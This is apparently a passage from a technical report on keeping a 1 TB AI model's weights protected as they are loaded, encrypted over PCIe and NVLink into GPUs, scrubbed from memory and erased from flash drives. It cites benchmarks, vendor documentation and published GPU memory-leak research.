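A loader that decrypts the entire model before transferring it can leave a terabyte of plaintext in host memory. Streaming, the chunk-by-chunk method from the previous section, avoids this by reusing the same buffers. If each of the eight processes uses two 16 MiB buffers, decrypting into one while transferring the other, together they hold at most 256 MiB of plaintext, less than 0.03% of the model. The GPU driver's buffers may hold some more plaintext.

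With streaming, a crash or a single memory snapshot during loading would reveal only a small part of the weights. An attacker who can keep reading the buffers could still collect all the weights as they pass through. Streaming works best if the owner has already divided and converted the matrices. Otherwise, the loader would have to hold a whole matrix in memory while rearranging it.

Several operating-system settings keep this plaintext off the disks:

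- Lock the buffers in memory. Linux lets a program mark memory that the system must not move to swap. With streaming, the loader needs to lock only a few hundred megabytes, plus the data key. Locking doesn't stop an administrator from reading the memory.
- Turn swap off. This also covers buffers that the programmers forgot to lock. If memory runs out, the operating system has to stop a program, which may take the model offline.
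- Disable crash dumps. Linux has separate settings for the memory of a failed program and for the memory of the whole system after a kernel crash, so the operator has to change both. Engineers who need dumps to diagnose faults can exclude just the buffers that hold weights and keys.

These settings still matter in a confidential VM. If the VM's operating system moves data to swap or writes a dump, the data goes from protected memory to a disk that the host controls. The VM has to encrypt the data first, for example with a temporary volume key like the one described in the previous section.

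The owner can also make the loader a small program separate from the inference server. The loader requests the data key, decrypts the chunks and passes the plaintext to the server. It then erases the key and exits before the server accepts any requests. The key is no longer in memory when users connect, so a bug in the much larger inference server can't reveal it.

The inference server can still read the weights, so an attacker who takes it over can steal them. But the attacker has to send out a terabyte of weights instead of a 32-byte key, and a limit on outgoing data can make that very slow.

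## Moving the weights into accelerator memory

The loader now has the plaintext weights in the confidential VM's private memory and must send each of the eight GPUs its 125 GB share over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its other devices. The host can't read the VM's private memory, but it can access the PCIe connection.

### The ordinary path

On a server without confidential computing, the GPU copies the weights from host memory by direct memory access (DMA), which requires very little work from the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a transfer speed of 51.6 GB/s to a B200. At that speed, copying 125 GB takes 2.4 seconds.

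The weights cross the connection as plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analyzers, which record everything that passes between the host and a device, are common because engineers use them to test new chips. A technician who fitted one to a GPU would record an eighth of the 1 TB model at the next restart. Getting the rest would take seven more analyzers or seven more restarts. An intruder who controls the host's software needs no equipment, since the processor can read an ordinary GPU's memory over the same connection.

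### Agreeing on a session key

In confidential-computing mode, the weights cross PCIe encrypted under a session key that the driver and the GPU establish when the VM starts. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret from the host even though the host can see all their messages. The exchange is part of SPDM, a standard protocol for secure sessions with devices.

In an example with small numbers, both sides start with the public values 2 and 11. The driver secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8 and sends 8. The GPU secretly picks 9, calculates 2⁹ = 512, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 6. The driver then raises 6 to the power of 3, the GPU raises 8 to the power of 9, and both divide by 11 and get a remainder of 7. The host sees 8 and 6, but not 3, 9 or 7. It could find those numbers here by trying every possibility, but real exchanges use numbers far too large for that.

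The GPU proves its identity during attestation, so the host can't simply pose as the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't mention a post-quantum alternative to Diffie-Hellman, so recorded transfers may be open to the same "harvest now, decrypt later" attack as stolen weight files.

### The transfer, block by block

The driver passes the ciphertext to the GPU through a bounce buffer, a staging area in the VM's shared memory. The transfer goes like this:

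1. The driver encrypts a block of weights with AES-GCM and the session key, which is 256 bits long.
2. It places the ciphertext and the tag in the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU fetches them over PCIe by DMA.
4. The GPU checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext to a protected region of its own memory.
5. The driver reuses the buffer for the next block.

Asad and Grunseid traced 8.44 GiB of data moving from the GPU to the VM, the opposite direction from loading weights. The driver handled about 517 KB at a time, which matched the size of the bounce buffer. At that size, each GPU's 125 GB would take about 242,000 blocks.

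Each block needs its own nonce, as with the chunks of a weight file. The driver and the GPU each keep a counter and increase it after every block, and the receiver always takes the nonce from its own counter. Suppose the host records block 40 and sends it again in place of block 41. The GPU tries to decrypt it with nonce 41, the tag doesn't match, and the GPU reports an error. The host can therefore interrupt the transfer, but it can't replace new data with old data unnoticed.

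The counter has 2^96 possible values, and loading a model in 242,000 blocks uses almost none of them. NVIDIA's software can also replace the session key periodically. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list periodic key replacement as unsupported for a VM with one B200, but this hardly matters for so few blocks.

The host can still observe when transfers happen and may be able to tell how large they are. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) identifies six kinds of data path between the VM and the GPU. It reports intercepting all 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GPU's control processor over the life of one VM, and finds that timing might reveal a transfer's size. Some command metadata on the H100 also remains unencrypted, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A thief might use this information to guess the shapes of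 the matrices, and so part of the architecture, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

### Encryption built into the link

With a bounce buffer, the processor must encrypt every byte and write it to a second place in memory. The link encryption mentioned in the previous section avoids both steps but needs a compatible CPU. The ports at each end of the PCIe link encrypt and decrypt the traffic using the Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) standard. A companion protocol, TDISP, lets the VM check the GPU and admit it to the VM's protected area.

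Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also let the encrypted traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described the method as a future alternative to bounce buffers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that the hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their system, so the example assumes a bounce buffer.

TDISP could also restore direct transfers from a network card to a GPU, which confidential-computing mode currently blocks. A model encrypted by its owner would still have to pass through the VM, which decrypts it.

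NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems connect the CPU and GPU with NVLink-C2C, a much faster link than PCIe. In *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, Aubrey, who works for NVIDIA, gives its bandwidth as 1.8 TB/s and lists encryption among its features. Near that speed, 125 GB of weights would cross in well under a second, so the link would no longer noticeably delay loading. Aubrey promises near-native performance but gives no measurements of the encrypted link.

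### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

After the transfer, the weights stay in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The GPU could protect them there by encrypting them, so that the memory chips hold only ciphertext, as AMD and Intel processors do for a confidential VM. Or it could store them as plaintext and block any attempt to read them from outside. NVIDIA's descriptions often don't clearly distinguish between these two protections.

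According to Edgeless Systems' *NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, decrypts its inputs on arrival and processes everything in plaintext from then on. NVIDIA left the H100's memory unencrypted because the memory chips sit inside the same package as the GPU, where common snooping tools can't easily reach them. NVIDIA's article on zero-trust AI factories nevertheless describes workloads on Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted", which is true of the VM's memory on the CPU but not of the H100's own memory.

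Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B200, encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the related B100 introduced HBM encryption, but its researchers couldn't test this because no cloud company offered the chip in confidential-computing mode. *CloakLM* (2026), which covers Blackwell and one other generation, says that the GPU controls access to HBM but the weights are stored there as plaintext.

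In NVIDIA's own paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU and mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but they never state that the contents of HBM are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they don't include HBM in their list of encrypted paths, and they didn't test the security. They found no loss of memory performance, as expected if the memory held plaintext, although fast encryption hardware could give the same result.

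The more specific evidence therefore favors plaintext on Blackwell, and an owner should assume it unless NVIDIA documents otherwise. An owner should assume the same for Rubin. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could describe either method. Aubrey's list of its encryption features includes the links between chips but not HBM. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts "every bus", but gives no details about the memory inside the GPU package.

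| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Contents of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Plaintext with access control |
| Blackwell | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or, with a compatible CPU, by the link | Encrypted | Probably plaintext with access control |
| Rubin | Encrypted by the link | Encrypted | No documented encryption |

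Access control still stops software on the host's processor from reading the protected region of GPU memory, and the GPU's internal engines can't write data outside that region unless they encrypt it first. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the GPU disables its hardware debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic health information. These restrictions prevent an administrator from dumping the weights from the GPU.

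Encryption would matter more against someone who attacks the hardware. The interposers described earlier plug in between a processor and its removable memory modules. HBM has no socket, so an attacker would have to open the GPU's package and tap tiny connections without breaking the chip. This is probably much harder, and none of the attacks covered so far did it. But an attacker who found a flaw in the access control would get plaintext. *CloakLM* proposes obfuscating the layout of the weights in GPU memory to hinder this kind of theft.

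*CloakLM* also argues that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. The GPU reads weights from HBM throughout inference, at up to about 8 TB/s on Blackwell and 22 TB/s on Rubin. Asad and Grunseid found that a fast CPU core can process 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, so matching Blackwell's memory bandwidth would take about 575 such cores.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates that encrypting an H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. The estimate multiplies a memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s by 75 operations per byte, which gives 225 trillion operations per second. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead, as they do in server CPUs. HBM encryption therefore looks possible, though computationally demanding.

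### Encryption between GPUs

Each of the eight GPUs holds part of the model, so they have to exchange intermediate results many times for every word the model produces. This traffic travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and can reveal information about users' requests. It includes weights only if the software copies them from one GPU to another, for example to start a new replica from one that is already running.

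NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for the H100 and H200 assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to one confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink to improve performance. The host's software can't access NVLink in this mode, but someone who managed to tap the wiring would get plaintext.

Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but the software to use them came after the chips. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user with eight B200s reported that NVLink didn't appear in their confidential VM. They were told a future release would add support, and a later post confirmed that it worked with driver 590. The 1 TB model needs this support because it doesn't fit on one GPU.

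According to the forum thread, encryption runs at or near the full speed of the connection. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 11–12% when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and about 18% when their computing cores did. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For two common operations that involve all the GPUs, their paper reports a loss of about 10%, but its measurements (156 GB/s instead of 185, and 130 instead of 149) show losses of 16% and 13%.

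Confidential-computing mode also blocks multicast, which lets a switch send the same data to several GPUs at once. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method.

### Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD

Anthropic runs its models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so the protection of its weights depends partly on which chip they are loaded onto. According to elsiejang1's survey of public documentation, only NVIDIA's accelerators appear to offer confidential computing on the chip itself.

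| Accelerator | Documented protection | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Secure startup and controlled debugging on the seventh generation; confidential VMs on the CPU | Confidential computing on the TPU |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by the Nitro System; attestation before the weights are decrypted | Memory encryption on the chip |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted, authenticated link to a confidential VM | A protected environment on the GPU |

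At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that the company's TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing, and that more demand might put it on the roadmap. Two earlier blog posts had suggested that the seventh-generation TPU supported it. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework listed TPUs with confidential-computing capabilities under its highest security level.

AMD uses SEV-TIO, an extension of its confidential VMs that admits devices through TDISP. This protects the weights on their way to the GPU, but the GPU has no secure enclave of its own. SEV-TIO also depends on the security of AMD's CPU, which researchers have attacked successfully.

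Amazon's chips lack memory encryption, but this matters less than it sounds because NVIDIA's H100 relies on access control instead, according to elsiejang1. NVIDIA's advantage is a documented mode in which the GPU blocks access by the host and signs a report to prove it. A model owner can keep its most sensitive models on chips with such a mode, but this becomes harder as the owner adds other kinds of hardware.

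### How fast the encrypted transfer is

Asad and Grunseid, who published their benchmark through the company Confidential.ai, tested one server with eight B200 GPUs and two Intel Xeon 6767P processors. They ran each test twice on the same GPUs and disks, once with GPU confidential-computing mode and Intel TDX protection for the VM turned on, and once with both off. This rules out differences between machines as an explanation for any gap in the results, but it doesn't separate the effect of the GPU setting from that of the CPU setting.

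The researchers also had to restart the server between runs, because earlier programs could leave a GPU in an abnormal state. In one early run without a restart, they measured a 16% slowdown for a workload whose true slowdown was 2%.

The path from the CPU to the GPU was tested by sending data to one B200 in blocks of different sizes. The last column applies the results to the 125 GB in the example.

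| Block size | Encrypted speed | Time for 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 67 s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 25 s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 17 s |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 13 s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 13 s |

Small blocks are slow because every encryption operation takes 3 to 6 microseconds to set up, regardless of block size. A loader should therefore pass the driver several megabytes at a time.

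Adding threads didn't speed up large transfers to the GPU. One thread sent 10.2 GB/s, as did four together, but eight sent only 7.8 GB/s and sixteen only 5.4 GB/s. The current software runs each GPU's secure session on a single CPU core, so extra threads have to wait for that core. The software reaches about 72% of the 13.9 GB/s that a core can encrypt. Loading several GPUs at once should help, because each has its own session and core.

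*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the overhead of confidential computing on Blackwell to a fixed delay for each crossing and to transfers that have to wait for one another. It finds that the relative overhead is larger than on earlier GPUs.

Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid give a much lower speed of 3.5 GB/s with the protections on, compared with 51.6 GB/s with them off, and describe the encrypted path as 15 to 19 times slower. At 10 GB/s, it would be only about five times slower. They don't explain the discrepancy or say how they measured the lower figure.

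Block size may explain the lower figure, since the first test would give about 3.5 GB/s for blocks somewhere between 64 KB and 256 KB. The number of GPUs may also matter, because the lower figure comes from measurements on four GPUs, and the paper reports elsewhere that sending a command to a GPU takes longer when eight of them share a confidential VM. Unoptimized software could be a third cause, because the H100 reached only about 4 GB/s when NVIDIA introduced the feature. The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations, so an operator should measure the speed on its own server.

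### The load time from end to end

If all eight GPUs load at once without slowing each other down, the transfer takes 2.4 seconds at 51.6 GB/s, 12.5 seconds at 10 GB/s and 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Encryption therefore adds between 10 and 33 seconds to this stage. How much it adds to the whole start depends on the other stages:

- Network. Downloading 1 TB at 400 gigabits per second takes 20 seconds.
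- Disk. Reading the model from a local cache takes about a minute at the speed of the NVIDIA prototype described earlier.
- Decryption. Removing the owner's encryption at 13.9 GB/s takes 72 seconds on one core, or 9 seconds if eight cores share the work. This is a best case, and the CryptoTensors loader was much slower.

A simple loader finishes each stage before it starts the next, so the total load time is the sum of the stages. A 20-second download, 9 seconds of decryption and a 12.5-second transfer at 10 GB/s take 41.5 seconds. A better loader overlaps the stages, decrypting chunk 2 and sending chunk 1 to the GPU while chunk 3 downloads. The total is then close to the time of the slowest stage, here the 20-second download.

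| Transfer speed per GPU | Download, in sequence | Download, overlapped | Local disk, in sequence | Local disk, overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unencrypted | 31 s | 20 s | 71 s | 60 s |
| 10 GB/s, encrypted | 42 s | 20 s | 82 s | 60 s |
| 3.5 GB/s, encrypted | 65 s | 36 s | 105 s | 60 s |

When the encrypted transfer to the GPUs overlaps with the download or disk read, it adds almost no time at 10 GB/s per GPU, because the GPUs can receive data faster than the network or disks deliver it. Eight GPUs at that rate receive 80 GB/s, or 640 gigabits per second. At 3.5 GB/s each, they receive only 224 gigabits per second, which slows a download over a 400-gigabit-per-second link but not one over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

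A server that saves the whole download to disk before loading it loses much of this benefit. Even if saving the files took no extra time, the server would need 20 seconds to download them and another 60 to read them back. Decrypting the weights and then transferring them at 10 GB/s would bring the total to about 102 seconds.

Overlapping also requires enough CPU cores. Each GPU needs one core to remove the owner's encryption and another to encrypt the weights again for the transfer, which makes sixteen cores in all. If one core per GPU did both jobs, decryption would take 9 seconds and re-encryption 12.5, for a total of 21.5 seconds, slightly longer than the download.

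A program can normally start a copy to the GPU and continue with other work. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that confidential-computing mode can make the program wait until the copy finishes. The loader therefore has to overlap copying with other work itself, by using a separate thread for each GPU's transfers. Pinned memory, which speeds up ordinary transfers, gave no benefit on Asad and Grunseid's system.

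These totals are probably optimistic for a confidential VM. Its network and disk traffic also passes through shared buffers, which slows downloads by an amount Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. They also left out attestation and VM startup. Their processors are newer than those in the DGX B200, so encryption may be slower on the example server.

Once the weights are loaded, a well-configured server loses only about 1–3% of its throughput to confidential computing, according to Asad and Grunseid. This assumes that the weights stay in GPU memory. An operator that switches between models on demand must repeat the transfer at every switch. If the next model is already decrypted in host memory, encryption increases the wait from 2.4 seconds to at least 12.5.

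## What remains after a model is unloaded

An operator that switches to another model first has to free the GPU memory that holds the old one. Freeing memory marks it as available for new data but doesn't erase it, so the old weights usually stay there until a program overwrites them.

Software can clear the old data just before the next program receives the memory (zeroing on allocation) or as soon as the last program gives it up (zeroing on release). Linux zeroes on allocation for ordinary programs, so a new program can't read what the last one left. Until the memory is reallocated, the old data stays in the memory chips, where the operating system's kernel or anyone who captures the whole memory can read it. Linux can also zero on release, but this option is off by default.

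Neither method clears memory that a program has finished using but hasn't returned to the system. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a random marker into each prompt, ran four open models with common desktop tools, and searched the program's memory afterwards. They recovered prompts after the model had answered, because several readable copies made during parsing and formatting remained. Overwriting removed many of these copies but not all. After the program ended, they found no markers in its memory regions, although they caution that this doesn't prove physical erasure.

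Their study didn't look for weights, but a loader that assembles, divides and converts matrices could leave copies in the same way.

### Accelerator memory

The GPU driver decides when to clear, or scrub, GPU memory. Normally it sends the zeroing commands to one of the GPU's copy engines. In confidential-computing mode it sends them to SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* traced this on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's open-source driver:

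1. A program releases memory, and the driver identifies the pages that need scrubbing.
2. The driver divides them into chunks and writes a zeroing command for each.
3. It signs the commands with a session key and puts them in shared memory.
4. SEC2 checks each signature and overwrites the chunk with zeros.
5. After the last chunk, the GPU flushes its caches and signals that the whole block is clear.

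Overwriting 125 GB would take about 16 milliseconds at the B200's full memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. SEC2 may work more slowly, but the time required is little reason to skip this step.

The host can read the zeroing commands, which aren't encrypted, but it can't forge them. It can also change the completion signal, which is unprotected, and a false signal might lead the driver to reuse a page that still contains weights. The GPU belongs to only one confidential VM at a time, so the next program to receive the page would be in the same VM. The host would therefore probably gain nothing, but the flaw could matter if one VM ran software from several customers.

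Resetting the GPU clears more than unloading the model does. The GPU is reset whenever an operator turns confidential-computing mode on or off, because the change takes effect only after a reset. SEC2 deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the rest of the machine can access it. In a setup guide from Lenovo Press, the host's administrator runs the tool that switches the mode and resets the GPU. A dishonest administrator can therefore delay the reset, but can't skip the wipe and then read the memory, because the GPU's own firmware does the wiping.

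The evidence for the wipe is weaker than the evidence for the scrubbing commands. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the wipe partly from NVIDIA's patents, because the firmware is closed and only the driver's side was observable.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic to its video memory, which sits outside the GPU's package. Any data left in those memory chips should therefore be ciphertext. The B200 in the example has no documented encryption of this kind, so its owner has to rely on scrubbing and resets.

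### What researchers have recovered from GPUs

The best-known case of leftover GPU data is the vulnerability described in Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024). GPU programs keep intermediate results in local memory, a small, fast area on the chip, and some GPUs didn't clear it between programs. An attacker running a program on the same GPU could read what another user's program had left there, even from a different container.

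On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of a GPU program leaked about 5.5 MB of data left in local memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that came to about 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The leaked data may also have included pieces of the weights, because matrix multiplication uses local memory, but the demonstration recovered text rather than weights.

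Trail of Bits found the LeftoverLocals flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and learned that some from Imagination were also affected. The CERT Coordination Center, which handled the disclosure, reported no sign of it in tests of NVIDIA devices. Apple and Qualcomm began releasing patches. AMD planned mitigations for March 2024 but, according to SecurityWeek, didn't intend to turn them on by default. SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via LeftoverLocals* explains that users of unpatched GPUs had a laborious alternative, which was to change every GPU program that used local memory so that it wrote zeros there before finishing.

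A more recent attack gives some indirect evidence about main GPU memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, to gain read and write access to all of a workstation GPU's memory. To find where another program kept its cryptographic keys, the attacker filled about 47 GB with a nonzero pattern and let that program run. Afterwards, about 100 pages contained zeros. This suggests that the driver clears pages as they pass between users, but it doesn't show whether the driver does so on allocation or on release.

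The keys stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, but copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds. Weights stay there as long as the model runs, so an attacker has time to copy them. *GPUBreach* also obtained model weights, but from a running inference server.

None of these studies recovered a complete set of weights from leftover data on a current data-center GPU. This is only mildly reassuring, because none describes a serious attempt to do so. *LeftoverLocals* targeted a model's answers, *GPUBreach* targeted keys and live weights, and the H100 study examined how scrubbing works rather than what it misses.

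### Weights parked in host memory

Operators sometimes keep a readable copy of an unloaded model on purpose, usually so they can switch between models faster. vLLM (2025) describes the case where two models each fit on a GPU, but not both at once, and reloading from disk takes 30 to 100 seconds or more per switch. vLLM's sleep mode makes switching 18 to 200 times faster.

According to vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, level 1 sleep copies the weights to host memory and frees the GPU memory. In the example, this puts 1 TB of plaintext weights into the server's 2 TB of main memory. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.7 GB/s for encrypted transfers from a B200 to a confidential VM, so eight GPUs working in parallel would need about 12 seconds to move their shares.

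The host still can't directly read weights kept in a confidential VM's memory. But they have moved from memory inside the GPU's package to removable memory modules, which researchers have shown can be attacked with interposers. The weights may also stay there for days while nobody uses the model.

Level 2 discards the weights instead, and the server has to load them again before the model can answer. vLLM still keeps everything else that the model placed in GPU memory while loading, including values computed from the weights. If a block of memory contains both weights and other data, vLLM saves the whole block. Operators can also choose weights to keep. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, level 2 frees 80 GiB per GPU and keeps 2.35 GiB per GPU in host memory, or 9.4 GiB in total. vLLM describes the discarded weights as "undefined" after waking, which does not guarantee that they were erased.

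The server accepts sleep commands over HTTP when it runs in development mode, and vLLM warns operators not to expose these commands to users. An attacker who could reach them might also put the model into level 1 sleep, creating an unintended plaintext copy of the weights in host memory.

### Buffers and the file cache

The loader's pinned buffers may still hold the last weights it sent to the GPUs. When the loader exits, the operating system takes the memory back and clears it before giving it to another program. A well-written loader overwrites the buffers before it exits, which takes almost no time for the 256 MiB in the streaming example.

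In confidential-computing mode, the GPU driver's bounce buffers are less of a concern because they contain only ciphertext. Eight buffers of about 517 KB together hold roughly 4 MB. The host can copy this data, but it is useless once the driver and the GPU delete their session key.

The file cache belongs to the operating system, so its contents remain after the inference server exits. If the operating system decrypted the weight files, up to 1 TB of plaintext may still be in the cache. An administrator can make Linux drop the cache, but this frees the memory without erasing it, so the old contents remain until the system reuses that memory.

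Shutting down a confidential VM makes the buffers, the file cache and any parked weights all unreadable, because the processor discards the temporary key that encrypts the VM's private memory. The operator doesn't have to spend time overwriting 2 TB. Pausing the VM doesn't have this effect, because the processor needs the key to resume the VM. For an ordinary VM, the operator has to rely on the hypervisor to clear the memory before another customer receives it.

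### The data key in memory

It is easy to leave a copy of the 32-byte data key in memory. Before AES encrypts or decrypts, it expands the key into 240 bytes of round keys, the first 32 of which are the original key. Overwriting the loader's copy therefore doesn't erase the key if the round keys remain in the cipher library's working memory. The network software that received the key from the broker may hold a third copy.

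The loader must do this clearing itself, while it is still running. Ordinary code for overwriting a variable may not be enough, because a compiler can remove a write to memory that the program never reads again. Programming libraries provide functions for overwriting memory that the compiler must leave in place. Languages such as Python copy and move data automatically, which makes it hard to be sure that no copy remains. A small separate loader that exits after loading also helps, since the operating system clears its memory before another program can use it.

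### Deleted files on flash drives

Deleting a file normally removes its directory entry but leaves its contents on the disk. Unencrypted model data in swap space, crash dumps or converted copies of the model may therefore be recoverable after deletion.

Overwriting the file doesn't reliably erase it from a flash drive. To spread wear evenly, the drive writes new data to fresh cells and erases the old ones later. It also has spare cells that the operating system can't address. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. If one of the example server's 3.84 TB cache disks had the same proportion of spare capacity, about 530 GB would be out of reach, enough to hold half of the 1 TB model.

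Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote this in the July 2025 public draft of guidance for US agencies that NIST finalized in September. The draft describes three methods of erasing, or "sanitizing", a drive:

- Clear. The operator overwrites everything that ordinary commands can reach. This stops someone who reads the drive through its normal connection.
- Purge. The operator issues a dedicated command, and the drive's firmware erases all of its cells or destroys its encryption key. Recovery should then be infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and the drive usually remains usable.
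- Destroy. The operator melts, burns or disintegrates the drive. The draft advises against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in each fragment.

Purging seems to be the minimum for a drive that has held plaintext weights before it leaves the operator's control. NIST's draft discourages the old practice of overwriting a drive many times because it adds very little protection. The final version leaves most of the technical details to an industry standard, IEEE 2883.

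These commands usually apply to the whole drive. An operator who wants to remove one model and keep the others has to erase only part of the drive, which the draft considers riskier because data may have spilled into other areas. If each model has its own volume key, the operator can destroy one key without affecting the other volumes. Cloud customers can't issue commands to the physical drives, so destroying a key may be their only option.

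### What destroying a key can erase

Destroying a key takes a fraction of a second, however large the model is. It makes the data encrypted with that key unreadable but does not affect any data that was ever stored on the drive unencrypted.

Suppose an operator saves a 500 GB test version of the model to an unencrypted flash drive on Monday and encrypts the drive on Tuesday. The drive writes the encrypted version to new cells, and some of the old cells still contain plaintext. Destroying the key on Wednesday makes the encrypted version unreadable, but a laboratory might still recover weights from the old cells. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore rule out destroying the key as a way to erase a drive if it held sensitive data before encryption, or if nobody knows whether it did.

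The operator also has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups. This is easy with the temporary volume key from the section on local disks, which exists only in one VM's memory. Destroying a server's copy of the data key isn't enough, because a wrapped copy is still in storage and other servers may be using the key. The owner would also have to withdraw access at the key service.

NIST says the final guidance clarifies when organizations may rely on keys managed outside the drive. NIST also tells them to erase keys using the method in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic modules.

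### If the process is killed or the power fails

When an operator or the operating system forcibly kills a program, the program can't run its own clean-up code, but the driver and the operating system still take back its memory. A power failure stops the driver and the operating system too, but memory chips lose their contents without power, usually within seconds or minutes at normal temperatures.

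| Location | Process killed | Power fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The driver frees it and should scrub it | Contents fade |
| Loader buffers and parked weights | Contents stay until the system reuses the memory | Contents fade |
| File cache | Contents stay | Contents fade |
| Data key in memory | Any copy stays until the system reuses the memory | Local copy fades; wrapped copy stays in storage |
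| Disk volume with a key only in memory | Readable inside the VM | Unreadable |
| Plaintext swap, dumps and snapshots on disk | Files stay | Files stay |

The operator can cut the power before a shutdown script deletes plaintext files, so an owner who doesn't trust the operator should prevent the software from writing those files at all.

### The copies of the 1 TB model

The next table shows the example at four stages, in order. In this example, the model runs in a confidential VM, the loader decrypts the weights in small chunks and then erases the data key, and swap and dumps are off. The operator puts the model into level 1 sleep, ends the process while it is asleep, and then shuts down the VM. The driver scrubs freed GPU memory, and the GPUs reset before anyone else uses them.

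| Location | After loading | After eviction to host memory | After process exit | After VM shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | 1 TB ciphertext | 1 TB ciphertext | 1 TB ciphertext | 1 TB ciphertext |
| Local disk | 1 TB ciphertext | 1 TB ciphertext | 1 TB ciphertext | 1 TB ciphertext |
| File cache in the VM | Up to 1 TB ciphertext | Somewhat less, to make room | Same as before | Unreadable |
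| Other private memory | Up to 256 MiB plaintext | 1 TB plaintext | Up to 1 TB plaintext in freed memory | Unreadable |
| Bounce buffers | About 4 MB ciphertext | About 4 MB ciphertext | About 4 MB ciphertext | Ciphertext without a session key |
| GPU memory | 1 TB plaintext | Zeros | Zeros | Zeros |

After a model is unloaded, no program in the VM can read its weights, but up to a terabyte of plaintext remains in freed memory. An attacker who takes over the VM's kernel could still collect it. Shutting down the VM as soon as the model is no longer needed removes this risk.

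An ordinary server whose operating system decrypts the disk leaves the weights much more exposed. After loading, it may have 1 TB of plaintext in the file cache and another 1 TB in GPU memory. Evicting the model from the GPU puts the second copy into host memory, where the two copies must share 2 TB of space. After the process exits, an administrator can still read the weights from the cache or open the files on the unlocked disk.

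### Checking that erasure happened

An operator can search a machine for data left behind after a model is unloaded. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) looked for traces of desktop AI tools by comparing complete disk images from before and after installation and capturing the machine's memory during use. An operator could adapt this approach to look for weights by searching the disk and memory after unloading for short sequences from the model. The sequences should come from both the original files and the weights as the GPU stores them, because the loader may have rearranged the weights.

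Checking a random sample of memory pages is often enough to detect a large failure to erase weights. If 1% of the pages in a GPU's memory still held weights, a check of 1,000 random pages would miss all of them with a probability of 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But the check works only if the operator can read the old contents. A new program that receives freshly zeroed memory finds only zeros, even if that memory held weights a moment earlier. In confidential-computing mode, the host can't inspect the GPU's protected memory.

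Another approach is to fill the memory with new data and check that the data is there. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tested a technique that could do this. It put 60 GB of challenge data into an H100's memory and timed the GPU's responses over 550 measurements. The test compares these times with those for data kept in host memory, which the GPU fetches over a slower connection. A remote owner could use the difference to detect an operator who only pretends to have filled the GPU's memory.

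The challenge has to fill nearly all of the GPU's memory. On an 80 GB H100, 60 GB of new data leaves room for 20 GB of old weights. If the owner sent a B200 a challenge the size of its 125 GB share of the model, 55 GB of weights could remain in the rest of its memory. Even a perfect result would show only that the weights are no longer in that GPU, since the operator could have copied them elsewhere beforehand.

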